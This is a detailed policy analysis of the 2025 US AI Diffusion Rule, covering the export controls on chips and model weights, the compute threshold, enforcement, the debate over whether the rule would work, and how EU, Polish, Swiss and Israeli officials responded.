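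BIS would presume denial of a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside the top tier. A top-tier company could receive the weights without a licence or VEU status at any site outside the bottom tier, provided the site met the requirements in the three security paragraphs with the 2026 deadline.

To decide whether a model was covered, a developer had to count its training operations. BIS explained the method with a simple network that has *N* weights. For each piece of training data:

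1. the network multiplies and adds once per weight to produce an output, which takes 2*N* operations;
2. working backwards to find how each weight should change takes another 4*N*;
3. the total is 6*N*, so training on *D* pieces of data takes 6*ND* operations.

By this formula, training a model with 400 billion weights on 40 trillion pieces of text takes 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, just under the threshold. Later training, such as fine-tuning, counted towards the total. If more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating that data. If the other model was also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it as well. Without this provision, a developer could have built a large model, used its output to train a smaller one and exported the smaller one freely.

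BIS extended the control to models trained abroad by adapting the foreign direct product rule. It treated a data centre as a plant and the weights as its product, so weights from a foreign data centre fell under US jurisdiction if they were produced on chips subject to US export rules. Suppose a French company trains a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in Lyon on Nvidia chips. It can send the weights without a licence to a Dutch company with a secure data centre, or to its own secure site in Brazil. To send them to a Polish company, it needs a US licence, which BIS would refuse by default. It needs no licence to publish the weights for anyone to download.

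BIS did not control published weights because it judged that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for now. In January 2025 it knew of no published model above the threshold. It also exempted unpublished models that were weaker than the best published one, since nobody would have a reason to steal them. To use this exemption, a developer had to estimate how many training operations it would take, with the most efficient published methods, to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. If its own model had used fewer, the model was exempt. Because the test counted operations and did not compare the two models directly, a developer with better secret methods could have exported a model stronger than any published one.

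The control also applied only when weights were moved. A Polish company with an ordinary licence for 50,000 H100s could have trained a model above the threshold and kept its weights in Poland, unless BIS had written a restriction into the licence. The ban on such training applied to approved companies and, through the top-tier certificate, to companies renting from many foreign data centres.

### Cloud providers

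BIS restricted cloud companies mainly through the promises they made as chip owners. It also added a warning to its guidance for exporters that if a provider's computers helped to train a model above the threshold for a customer headquartered outside the top tier, there was a substantial risk that the customer would take the weights abroad without a licence. The provider should ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so. A provider that went ahead without taking these steps might have helped the customer break the law.

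In the preamble, BIS presented this warning as advice for American providers that rent computers to the US subsidiaries of foreign companies, but the text of the warning was broader. It concerned what happened to the weights after training. Customers outside the top tier could still rent chips for smaller models or use finished models over the internet. BIS returned to remote access in its rule of November 2026.

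### The threshold and the models of 2026

BIS set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> training operations because weaker models were already stored around the world, so controlling them would achieve little. Its experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS treated training operations as a reasonable proxy for what a model can do, citing a consensus that more computation gives better performance "given a fixed model architecture". That condition matters because developers change their methods.

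By the end of 2026, training compute had become a poor proxy for capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That total includes the later stages of training, according to a clarification relayed by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. If operations are simply counted, Anthropic could therefore have sent the weights of some of the world's most capable models to a data centre in any middle-tier country without a licence under this control.

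Two things weaken that conclusion. First, "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the LessWrong post, guessed that the largest Claude models had used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Second, BIS would have counted some operations that Anthropic may have left out. If a smaller Claude model learned heavily from the unpublished output of a larger one, counting the larger model's training could have put the smaller model over the threshold.

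Even so, the control would have missed some of the frontier models it was aimed at. BIS's only automatic adjustment, the exemption for models weaker than the best published one, would have made this worse, because it could raise the effective threshold as published models improved. Efficiency gains called for a lower threshold, but BIS specified that better algorithms should not lower the figure, so lowering it would have taken a new rule.

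Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly said of AI regulation in general that a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, used alone, could miss capable models. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported his comments in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had recommended 10<sup>25</sup> since June. An export control set at 10<sup>25</sup> would bring back BIS's original difficulty, because it would cover many more models that foreign developers can already match.

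BIS had promised to consider better measures as they appeared. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories use it to set limits for themselves. Kaplan welcomed the idea but said it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Pretraining loss is also measured inside the laboratory, so a regulator would have to trust the developer or gain access to its systems.

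The same problem affects a count of operations. Laboratories usually keep their counts secret, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude had typically been too high. BIS let developers classify their own models or ask it for a ruling. BIS could not have caught a false classification by consulting outside estimates.

### Checks, penalties and appeals

| Who owed the duty | How BIS could check | What could follow a breach |
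|---|---|---|
| Exporter | Certificates, notices and records | Penalties under US export law |
| Top-tier buyer | Signed certificate, with no regular reports or inspections | Presumably penalties under US export law |
| Approved chip owner | Chip counts, yearly security assessment, records, site inspections | Loss of approval in one country or worldwide; refusal of allocations or licences; other US penalties |
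| Cloud provider | The provider's own enquiries | Possible liability for aiding an illegal export |
| Developer of a controlled model | The developer's own count of operations, or a BIS ruling on request | Penalties for exporting without a licence |
| Recipient government | Not specified | Loss of approval for companies in its country |

Only the duties of approved chip owners came with anything like a verification system. The yearly outside assessment covered security, but the companies reported their own chip counts. To check those counts, BIS would have needed to send inspectors or compare them with sellers' records.

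The penalties in Supplement No. 10 mostly threatened a company's future supplies. The supplement did not require a company that lost its approval to return its chips or switch them off. A firm that planned to keep expanding would therefore have had a stronger reason to comply than one that had already bought what it needed.

American officials made every decision, from the first approval to revocation. The host government had no vote, and the rule created no neutral body to settle disputes. Supplement No. 10 has no appeal procedure, so a company that lost its status would have had to seek a remedy under the general export regulations.

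### What the United States owed in return

The United States offered easier access to chips but did not promise them to anyone. Officials could refuse an application even under a presumption of approval, and a government that gave assurances was not guaranteed a minimum increase in its allocation.

BIS did accept a few limits on its own conduct. Besides its undertaking to UVEU applicants, it said it would bar approved companies from selling access to finished models, or renting out chips to run them, only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. This modest guarantee of equal treatment would have mattered to a cloud company whose customers wanted to use AI rather than train it. BIS also promised to publish how much of each country's allocation remained. Goods already in transit when the new requirements took effect would have had about a month to arrive under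 the old terms.

The allocations were much less secure. The yearly review was meant to set figures for the years after 2027, but BIS could also change the earlier ones. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the rule, BIS could amend its regulations without first publishing a proposal or inviting comments, and it had issued the AI Diffusion Rule that way. Recipient governments would have had no part in the review. If the terms changed, the rule did not require BIS to compensate a company that had already replaced its Chinese equipment and rebuilt its data centre to qualify.

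## The American argument over whether the tiers would work, January to May 2025

These duties would have had little effect unless middle-tier buyers needed American chips badly enough to accept them. Between January and May 2025, American officials, companies and think tanks disagreed about whether buyers needed the chips that badly. Some argued in formal comments, and the docket of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) recorded 67. Others used blog posts, podcasts and newspaper columns.

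### The designers' case

The officials behind the rule had a precedent in G42, an Emirati technology company. After the United States began requiring licences in 2023 for chips bound for the United Arab Emirates, G42 spent months negotiating to get Nvidia chips. It got them after it sold its holdings in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), Microsoft and the Biden administration both considered this an important achievement, but the talks had frustrated most of those involved and looked far too slow to repeat country by country. The rule offered comparable terms through a standard application.

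Officials expected buyers to accept the rule's conditions because there were few other suppliers. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim, 2025), a paper for the think tank RAND, described computing power as a "strategic leverage point" for shaping how AI spreads. American companies designed most of the good AI chips, and China could not meet its own demand. By this reasoning, a data-centre company in Brazil or Kenya would accept inspections and security standards rather than go without chips.

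Lennart Heim developed the point in ChinaTalk's podcast *AI Diffusion Export Controls*. Smugglers can move a chip after its sale, and a distant customer can use it over a network, so a single check at the time of sale achieves little. Approved status would have given BIS a continuing relationship with the chips' operator, which would have had to keep checking its own customers. Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant on the same podcast, described reports that the owner of a data centre packed up the whole installation and shipped it out after Nvidia had inspected it once.

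The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also limited where companies could build, which leverage does not explain. In the press release for the rule, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (BIS, 2025), national security adviser Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries. *Biden admin to announce AI rule to 'enhance' national security* (Stoddart, 2025) reported that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo also told reporters the focus was on the frontier. The idea had circulated in Washington for months. In December 2024, the Carnegie Endowment found its clearest statement in a memo by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and summarized the goal as physical control of the most advanced AI by the United States and its trusted partners.

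The security argument for physical control is that a hostile government can seize chips or steal model weights inside its own territory. In the rule's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited US intelligence assessments that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. Also, a supplier can cut off a customer who rents computing power but cannot easily disable chips the customer owns.

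There was also an industrial argument. Goodrich pointed out that the American share of semiconductor manufacturing had fallen from nearly 40% in 1990 to under 20%, while governments in Asia paid companies to build factories there. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had more than a trillion dollars between them and wanted data centres. On this view, Washington had to act before the largest clusters moved abroad, because bringing them back would be slow and expensive.

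Finally, the designers promised a predictable path to approval. The Export Control Reform Act calls for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely", and BIS cited this standard when it gave companies four months to comply. Before the rule, Heim explained, Microsoft had needed a licence for every shipment to a data centre in the Emirates. With universal status, it would have needed one approval for the entire middle tier.

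Heim conceded that export controls were a blunt tool and said it would be wrong to expect both security and unrestricted trade.

### What the companies wanted

Oracle attacked the rule before BIS published it. Its executive vice president, Ken Glueck, wrote blog posts against it in December 2024 and early January 2025, and Carnegie quoted the company calling it "by far history's worst government technology idea". The rule threatened both Oracle's expansion plans and its existing business. The company, which sells cloud computing, had planned much of its growth in Malaysia, and Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, another guest on ChinaTalk, said that one of its top customers was ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

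Nvidia lobbied just as hard. It sells the chips, so any cap on a country also limits Nvidia's sales there. The two companies argued that most of the world would buy from Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent rather than deal with American paperwork. Nvidia also complained that the rule covered gaming hardware. Heim replied that for the middle tier it covered only data-centre chips, which is correct for ordinary gamers.

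Whether the caps would have reduced Nvidia's total sales depends on what was scarce. If the world was short of chips, Nvidia could have sold chips meant for Malaysia to a buyer in Texas. Patel thought the shortage was in data centres, and that the West would not have had room for many of the chips refused to the middle tier. Rhodium Group calculated that over five years the United States had added enough generating capacity to supply 90 terawatt-hours a year beyond its growth in demand. That is about 10 gigawatts running continuously, so in theory the electricity was available, but permits, sites and grid equipment were harder to get. Carnegie thought the rule made sense only alongside reforms to American permitting and energy policy, and the Biden administration issued an executive order on data-centre construction at about the same time as the rule.

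The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, objected that BIS had rushed out a major change days before a new president took office, without meaningful input from industry. The White House said it had spent ten months talking to companies, Congress and allies. Both statements can be true, since BIS had held meetings but had not published a draft for comment.

Microsoft's interests were more mixed. Universal status would have suited a large cloud company with lawyers and existing federal security certification, and would have hurt smaller competitors, but the 7% limit restricted Microsoft's expansion. In February its president, Brad Smith, objected to the limits on building in middle-tier countries and warned that they would help Chinese suppliers, but he did not oppose the security standards.

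The companies' protests may have been partly bargaining. Goodrich suggested watching what companies told their shareholders, because firms had previously called a control catastrophic in public and then reported little effect on their business. When he spoke in January, he had not seen any company warn investors of serious harm from the rule. Heim added that companies may have protested so loudly because a new administration might scrap the rule.

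Anthropic wanted BIS to keep the rule and tighten it. In Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the company asked for four main changes:

- a lower limit on small orders, since 1,700 H100s cost about $40 million and BIS would not have reviewed the purchase;
- a way for countries with good data-centre security and export controls to move up a tier;
- compulsory agreements with countries at high risk of smuggling before they could host more than 50,000 chips from American companies;
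- more money and staff for enforcement at BIS.

The agreements would have set out some of what governments had to promise, which BIS had declined to do. A country would have had to align its export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and remote access by China, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. Anthropic also opposed any pause in the rule while officials revised it, arguing that Chinese companies would use the time to stockpile.

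Anthropic's evidence on smuggling was uneven. It cited a clearly relevant case in which Singaporean prosecutors had alleged a $390 million scheme involving servers with Nvidia chips. It also cited a South Korean case in which smugglers sent 53,000 chips worth $12 million to China. Those chips were worth about $226 each, when a single H100 cost roughly $25,000, so they can hardly have been the kind the rule was meant to control.

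Anthropic had its own commercial interest. It buys or rents large amounts of computing power, does not sell chips, and keeps its model weights private. It told BIS that a shortage of chips was holding back American laboratories, so limits on foreign buyers could have left more chips for companies like Anthropic. Rhodium Group noted that Anthropic and OpenAI would gain from controls that made it harder for foreign challengers to emerge. Meta, which publishes its model weights, mostly stayed out of the argument over China controls but lobbied against restrictions on open models.

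Republicans were divided over the rule. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, defended the approach in the *Wall Street Journal*. The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party had urged the Biden administration to go ahead with the rule, while some other Republicans attacked it.

### Partners in the middle tier

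Think tank analysts worried less about lost sales than about what excluded countries would do over time. Carnegie warned that other countries might see measures Washington considered responsible as coercion on behalf of American technology firms. It pointed to India and to "almost two dozen" NATO members in the middle tier. The correct number of NATO members is 19, which is more than half the alliance.

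CSIS made the broadest version of this argument. It doubted that excluded states would simply choose between Washington and Beijing, and expected some to seek a "Third Way" by building a modest AI industry that neither country could shut down. They might pool their chip allocations regionally, design cheaper chips for narrow industrial uses, or adopt RISC-V, an open standard for chip design. CSIS compared the possible shock to the 2019 US sanctions on Huawei and ZTE, which had pushed China towards self-sufficiency. CSIS acknowledged that the comparison is loose, because the middle tier, unlike the targeted Chinese companies, could still buy American chips.

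CSIS also disliked the answer that most of these countries were never going to build frontier models anyway, because forbidding a country to try breeds more resentment than telling it that it is unlikely to succeed. It proposed an intermediate "Tier 2A" with larger allocations, quicker approvals and published requirements for promotion.

Rhodium Group saw a problem in Europe, where the rule split the EU's single market between two tiers. It also thought other governments might bring competition cases if universal status appeared to protect large American cloud companies. CSIS thought the Trump administration would more likely than not embrace and expand the rule. Rhodium's prediction that officials would simplify the tiers and leave more room for deals with individual countries proved much closer.

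### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025, a week after BIS announced the rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. R1 performed about as well as o1, which OpenAI had introduced four months earlier. DeepSeek charged about 4% of OpenAI's price for access and published the weights for anyone to download.

Opponents of chip controls argued that if a Chinese company with limited hardware could match OpenAI so quickly, a cap on chips seemed a poor way to preserve an American lead. Rhodium rejected the stronger form of this argument, reasoning that developers with more chips could also adopt DeepSeek's methods and would probably use the savings to build larger models.

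Anthropic went further and treated R1 as support for the controls. DeepSeek had bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted them. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had named the embargo on advanced chips as the company's main constraint, and said that Chinese laboratories might need up to four times as much computing power as American ones for the same result. Liang's remarks are useful evidence, although a founder has some reason to emphasise the handicaps his company overcame. The A100 purchase is weaker evidence because it preceded the controls. It shows that DeepSeek needed American chips, but it is little help in judging how well the controls worked.

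Anthropic also cited figures from the research group Epoch AI that put the growth in training computation since late 2021 at fivefold a year for American laboratories and threefold for Chinese ones. At those rates the ratio of American to Chinese computation grows by about two thirds every year. But R1 had just shown that capability need not rise in step with computation. Kaplan's later disclosure about the Claude models of 2026 suggests that efficiency deserved more weight than Anthropic gave it in 2025.

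R1 had opposite effects on the AI Diffusion Rule's two main parts, the controls on model weights and on chips. It weakened the control on weights, since a company in Poland or India could now download a strong reasoning model without anyone's permission. CSIS feared that such countries would build on Chinese open models because those came without American conditions. But people still need chips to run a downloaded model, and reasoning models do better when they spend more computation on each answer. The growth of DeepSeek's own app stalled when new users overwhelmed the company's limited hardware. R1 therefore probably increased the demand for chips, on which American leverage depended.

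It also made the caps look less well designed. BIS had based its company limits on the size of training clusters, but a growing share of computation was going to answering users' requests. Nvidia's H20, which the caps did not cover, was suited to that work.

### Would buyers turn to Chinese chips?

In early 2025, the evidence on Chinese supply supported the rule's designers. Of the 263 AI models whose hardware Epoch AI had identified, only two had used Huawei's Ascend chips. Rhodium Group found that Huawei was building data centres abroad, particularly in the Middle East and North Africa, but that none had the hardware for AI work. Goodrich said that nobody had found a data centre outside China with Chinese-made chips equivalent to even 10,000 H100s.

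Chinese chips were better than critics of Chinese industry sometimes implied. CSIS found Nvidia's newest Blackwell chip five to eight times faster than Huawei's Ascend 910B, but Anthropic cited the newer Ascend 910C, which performs 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That gives the 910C a TPP of about 12,500, four fifths of an H100's, although it did only half as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200.

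Quantity was the larger obstacle. SemiAnalysis projected that by the end of 2025 China would have made 1.8 million Ascend chips, while American laboratories and cloud companies would have deployed 14.3 million AI chips, mostly faster ones, in the United States alone. Later forecasts depended on the yield, the share of chips made without fatal defects. Sources conflict on this figure. Anthropic wrote that the yield for the 910B had stayed at 20%, while Rhodium cited press reports that the yield for Huawei's AI chips had doubled to 40% in a year.

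Software gave buyers another reason to stay with Nvidia. Most AI developers write for its CUDA platform, and Goodrich doubted that a company in Thailand would have the staff to rewrite its software for Huawei's equivalent. Yet Heim thought the rule was most likely to fail if officials assumed that China's weakness in 2025 would last. He wanted intelligence agencies to monitor Chinese exports and BIS to loosen the limits if those exports grew.

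Nearly two years later, China is still short of chips. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It attributed the gap to chips, since China has plenty of energy but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

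The software barrier seems to have weakened faster. In April 2025, Anthropic cited a report that DeepSeek thought Chinese hardware and software were years from a viable alternative. By December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (TechNode, 2026, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*). Answering users' requests is easier to move to a new chip than training is, and few companies in the middle tier could match DeepSeek's engineers. Still, a buyer who only wants to run models may now have a more realistic Chinese option, if Huawei has chips to spare.

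So far, analysts have instead documented Chinese companies going abroad to use Nvidia chips. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres, and that Tencent had agreed a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. By CSIS's conversion, those chips are equivalent to about 34,000 H100s. Such rentals were legal at the time.

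The AI Diffusion Rule would not necessarily have stopped the Tencent deal. As a top-tier buyer, the Japanese provider could not have rented out chips for the largest training runs, but Tencent could have used them for smaller models or to serve customers. The White House said in 2025 that it meant to leave general-purpose access open even to countries of concern.

None of this directly tests the companies' prediction, because no buyer ever had to choose between the rule's conditions and a Chinese supplier. The later evidence supports the designers' view of what China could sell, but it does not show how many governments would have bought an inferior product to avoid American terms. CSIS expected a shift to Chinese suppliers to take years.

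### Would the caps have restricted any country before 2027?

Supporters thought the caps would affect few countries. Goodrich pointed out that the supercomputer the United States had just installed to model nuclear weapons had 44,000 processors, so any middle-tier country could have built one of similar size within its allocation. Carnegie expected the rule to matter mainly to the few states with the ambition and means to build major AI data centres.

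The allocation was tight for those few countries. An H100 uses about 700 watts, or roughly 1,400 with its share of the server, network and cooling, so a country allocation of 50,000 H100s would have filled about 70 megawatts of data-centre space. CSIS, using SemiAnalysis figures, expected Malaysia's data-centre capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half of that suited to Nvidia's most advanced chips. That portion could power around 1.2 million H100s, about 24 times the allocation. India had about 3,000 megawatts planned, and developers in Brazil had proposed a single campus of 4,750 megawatts.

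Approved status would have relieved much of this pressure. G42 and its data-centre business planned 406 megawatts, almost six times the Emirates' allocation. That would just have fitted within the 2027 limit for one approved company, about 450 megawatts on the same assumptions. BIS had intended the higher limit as an incentive to seek approval.

Malaysia fits that picture less well because so much of the demand there was Chinese. CSIS expected ByteDance to lease 628 megawatts by 2027, enough capacity for nine country allocations. The cap would have limited Malaysia's growth, but also the growth that worried BIS. Nobody outside the supply chain knew how much of the region's demand was local, and Goodrich declined to estimate the share.

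BIS never issued licences against the allocations, so there is no official count of which countries would have used them up. The investment that followed suggests strong demand. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in 2026 that American cloud companies were putting more than $21 billion into AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. A fifth of that would buy about 168,000 H100s at CSIS's price of about $25,000 each, more than the three countries' combined allocations of 150,000. But if these companies had universal status, their chips would not have counted against the allocations. The local firms competing with them would have been more likely to reach the cap.

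### Could BIS have processed the applications?

The designers expected universal approvals to reduce BIS's workload. Heim said they knew the agency was short of money and wanted it to concentrate on the largest data centres. CSIS agreed that fewer licences might free staff for enforcement, and suggested automated tracking of chips.

That saving applied to shipments to the Gulf states, but large buyers in much of the middle tier would have needed licences for the first time. The change in the total number of licences depended on how many of these buyers would have placed orders above the small-order limit, and BIS had poor information about that. Goodrich compared checking the world's data centres, without knowing where they all were, to looking for a needle in a haystack. He supported the rule but was not sure the Commerce Department could carry out something so large.

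Delay would have hurt some applicants much more than others. A data-centre company typically borrows heavily and needs paying customers soon after it opens. CSIS reasoned that a Malaysian owner waiting for national approval, which required agreement from four federal departments, would have to make loan payments while its racks sat empty. The owner would do better to lease the building to an American cloud company that already had universal status. Delays at BIS would therefore have moved business to American firms even if it eventually approved every local applicant. Goodrich was less troubled by this and asked whether a small Nepalese cloud supplier that could not get through the process should be building an AI data centre at all.

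BIS never had to process the full volume of applications. The closest precedent is the G42 case, in which officials spent months on a single company that both governments wanted to see succeed.

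## How states outside the top group responded, January to May 2025

BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, and the first foreign protests came the same day. Until BIS announced on 13 May that it would rescind the rule, governments in the middle tier mostly asked Washington to move them up or exempt them. They offered little in return, at least in public. The European Union, Poland, Switzerland and Israel are the best-documented cases.

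| Government | Speaker and date | Main complaint | Remedy sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, 13 January | Limits applied to some EU members and not to others | Unlimited purchases for the whole EU |
| Poland | Dariusz Standerski, from 15 January | Nobody could explain why a close ally was in the middle tier | A place in the top tier |
| Switzerland | Guy Parmelin, late January | The categories were hard to understand | Full access to chips |
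| Israel | Benjamin Netanyahu, 7 February | Israel was among the restricted countries | A waiver |

### No explanation for the tiers

The European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* argued that the EU cooperated closely with the United States on security and was an economic opportunity for it, "not a security risk". Virkkunen and Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, had already complained to the Biden administration and looked forward to dealing with the next one.

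Poland's government gave the fullest public account of what American officials said in reply. Its embassy in Washington had asked for the reasons behind the ranking by 15 January, according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025), a report by the Polish Press Agency. In a letter to parliament on 9 March, Standerski (2025), a deputy digital affairs minister, listed the contacts that followed:

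- On 14 January, staff from the American embassy in Warsaw could not tell the foreign ministry which factors had kept Poland out of the top tier.
- On 15 January, the American ambassador, Mark Brzezinski, promised more talks at technical and political level.
- On 16 January, Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, took part in a meeting where the American side suggested that it might review Poland's position. It gave no details.

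Standerski called Poland's placement incomprehensible and unacceptable, and wrote that his ministry knew of no consultation with Poland before the announcement. The White House's ten months of talks before the rule therefore either left Poland out or took place without the digital ministry's knowledge.

The European Commission learned no more than Poland did. Leopoldo Rubinacci, a senior trade official there, told members of the European Parliament on 19 February that the United States had "simply not given us an explanation for their choice", according to Agence Europe's *MEPs want to know European Commission’s strategy for responding to Donald Trump’s*. Some members were annoyed that he did not know more. The Swiss economics minister, Guy Parmelin, wondered aloud whether Washington had security concerns or wanted to slow Swiss development, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in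 middle of US-China race for AI dominance*.

BIS had published its criteria only in general terms, so without an explanation, a government that failed them could not tell which of its laws to change. Krzysztof Szczucki, a member of the Polish parliament, asked whether Poland had been left out of the top group because it had not passed a new cybersecurity law and excluded "high-risk suppliers", a term that European governments use mainly for Chinese telecoms companies. This was a reasonable guess, since BIS wanted approved companies to stop depending on Chinese networking equipment. In his answer of 2 March, Standerski described Poland's cybersecurity spending and its close work with American agencies, but did not say whether the missing law might have mattered.

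*Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel*, an article in the Israeli newspaper Globes, attributed Israel's place outside the top group to its failure to adopt rules against technology leaking to China, which the United States had requested since 2021. The two governments had signed a memorandum on managing such risks, but the Israeli coalition behind it fell before they could conclude a full agreement, and the next government gave the matter low priority. The article named no American official who confirmed this explanation.

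### Dividing the single market

The rule put 10 EU member states in the top tier and 17 in the middle tier. According to *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), a European Parliament briefing for a debate on 11 February, the MEPs who tabled the question complained that the tiers challenged the EU's single market and endangered its common approach to AI. The Parliament held the debate but did not vote on a resolution.

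This objection had a practical basis. A Czech cloud company that wanted a large cluster in Munich would have needed an American licence, while a German competitor in the same city would not. The German company's certificate would also have required it to get permission from BIS before passing its chips to the Czech company. The certificate would therefore have restricted trade between EU countries in goods that normally move freely.

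Virkkunen raised the matter by telephone with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. According to Standerski, Virkkunen told him on 16 January that discrimination between member states was incompatible with the principles of the single market, and that she expected top-tier treatment for all of them. Those principles bind the EU and its members but not the United States.

Washington could also have defended treating EU members separately by pointing out that export control in the EU is still partly national. Russia has blocked updates to the control lists that states used to agree by consensus, and some governments have responded by adding new technologies to their own lists. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *Swiss government announces amendment of dual use goods control lists to harmonize*, names the Netherlands, France, Italy and Spain among them. All four were in the top tier, which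 fits the suspicion at CSIS that BIS favoured countries whose controls resembled American ones. But four countries are a small sample, and the American officials who met the Poles did not give this reason.

Poland used its rotating presidency of the EU's Council to press for a joint response. On 28 January, Poland's committee for the presidency approved talking points that called the division a dangerous precedent and encouraged the Commission to negotiate for the whole EU. On 6 February, member states sent the Commission the national positions it had requested. The Commission promised to talk to the Trump administration, but Rubinacci said two weeks later that negotiations were on hold while the Americans settled their own AI policy.

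The European Commission's demand would have moved Portugal and the Baltic states, like Poland, into the top tier. CEPA's *Trump should support European AI allies*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, described the Polish and Baltic governments as deeply concerned and, in some people's view, furious. In May, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) was still asking for a single top-tier designation for all EU member states.

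### How many chips these countries needed

American officials had a better answer to the complaint that the caps would hold back national AI plans. When the rule came out, the White House pointed to the small-order exception, the possibility of doubling a country's allocation and the much higher limits for approved companies. The Polish government's own figures supported this reply. Standerski said the country was using less than 10% of its new import limit, or fewer than 5,000 advanced chips (Notes from Poland, *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries with restricted AI*, 2025). Chips already in Poland did not count against the limit, so the country would have started with all 50,000 available.

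Poland's spending plans would not have used up its allocation quickly either. In January the digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, promised 4.5 billion zloty (about $1.1 billion) for an "AI Fund" that year. At roughly $25,000 per H100, that would have bought about 44,000 chips if none of it went on buildings or electricity, and the newspaper *Gazeta Wyborcza* noted that the money was not solely for AI. Standerski described a more specific and much smaller plan in a letter of 16 February. The government would spend about 200 million zloty in 2026 to upgrade further computing centres, with Poznań the leading candidate. That would buy some 2,000 H100s, not far above the 1,700 that one buyer could import each year without a licence. Poland was also paying €10 million towards a supercomputer in Finland, but those chips would not have counted against Poland's allocation because Finland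 was in the top tier.

Standerski accepted that the limit would not stop Polish AI development in 2025 or 2026, but called it a long-term problem. The Polish Institute of International Affairs' *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025) similarly predicted no noticeable effect in the short term, but possible harm later to the development of advanced models. After Washington gave up the rule in May, Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, called the affair "a storm in a teacup" and said the quota was five times what the country needed, according to PAP's *US to scrap restrictions on advanced chips exports to Poland*.

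Swiss estimates were more alarming, but they left out the small-order exception. CH++, a Swiss non-profit that promotes science and technology, calculated that the country's allocation would cover about 16,500 of the newest chips, and that its 20 largest companies could easily use 60% of them. That share is 474 million TPP, or an average of 23.7 million per company over three years. Under the small-order exception, each company could have bought 26.9 million TPP every year outside the allocation, so the average company could have met its estimated three-year need in a single year without a licence. In practice, demand would vary between companies, and a bank or drug maker that wanted one big cluster might have exceeded the exception.

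Public research had more to lose. Switzerland's national supercomputer, Alps, has 10,752 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each with a processor roughly as fast as an H100, and a second machine of that size would have taken about a fifth of the allocation. Maria Grazia Giuffreda of the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre told Swissinfo that the centre had enough chips for the time being, but she was thinking of an upgrade between 2028 and 2032. BIS had set no allocations for those years, so the generous current ones could not have reassured her. Science Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported similar long-term concerns in the EU, where some feared that the controls would derail plans to train AI models on European supercomputers.

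The Israeli newspaper Globes expected most companies and institutions to stay within the small-order exception. It was more concerned that the 7% limit on American cloud companies would lead them to prefer building in exempt countries. Government ministries worried that Israeli founders would follow the cloud companies there. A larger allocation for Israel would not have solved this, because the 7% limit applied to the cloud companies.

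Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, made another complaint, unrelated to quantity. He concluded from the rule that middle-tier countries "should forget about developing their own superintelligence". Poland was far from such a project in 2025, but CSIS had expected this resentment.

### Lobbying for a better tier

Netanyahu asked for an exemption for Israel on 7 February in a meeting with Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, who discussed the issue but made no promises, according to Axios' *Netanyahu asked U.S. for AI chip export waiver* (2025). A senior administration official, citing national security, told Axios, "We can't start making exceptions right now." But three days after the meeting, Netanyahu told Israelis that the Americans were planning to lift the restrictions. Globes reported a more cautious view, that Washington would want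 something in return and might include the question in a wider Middle East agreement.

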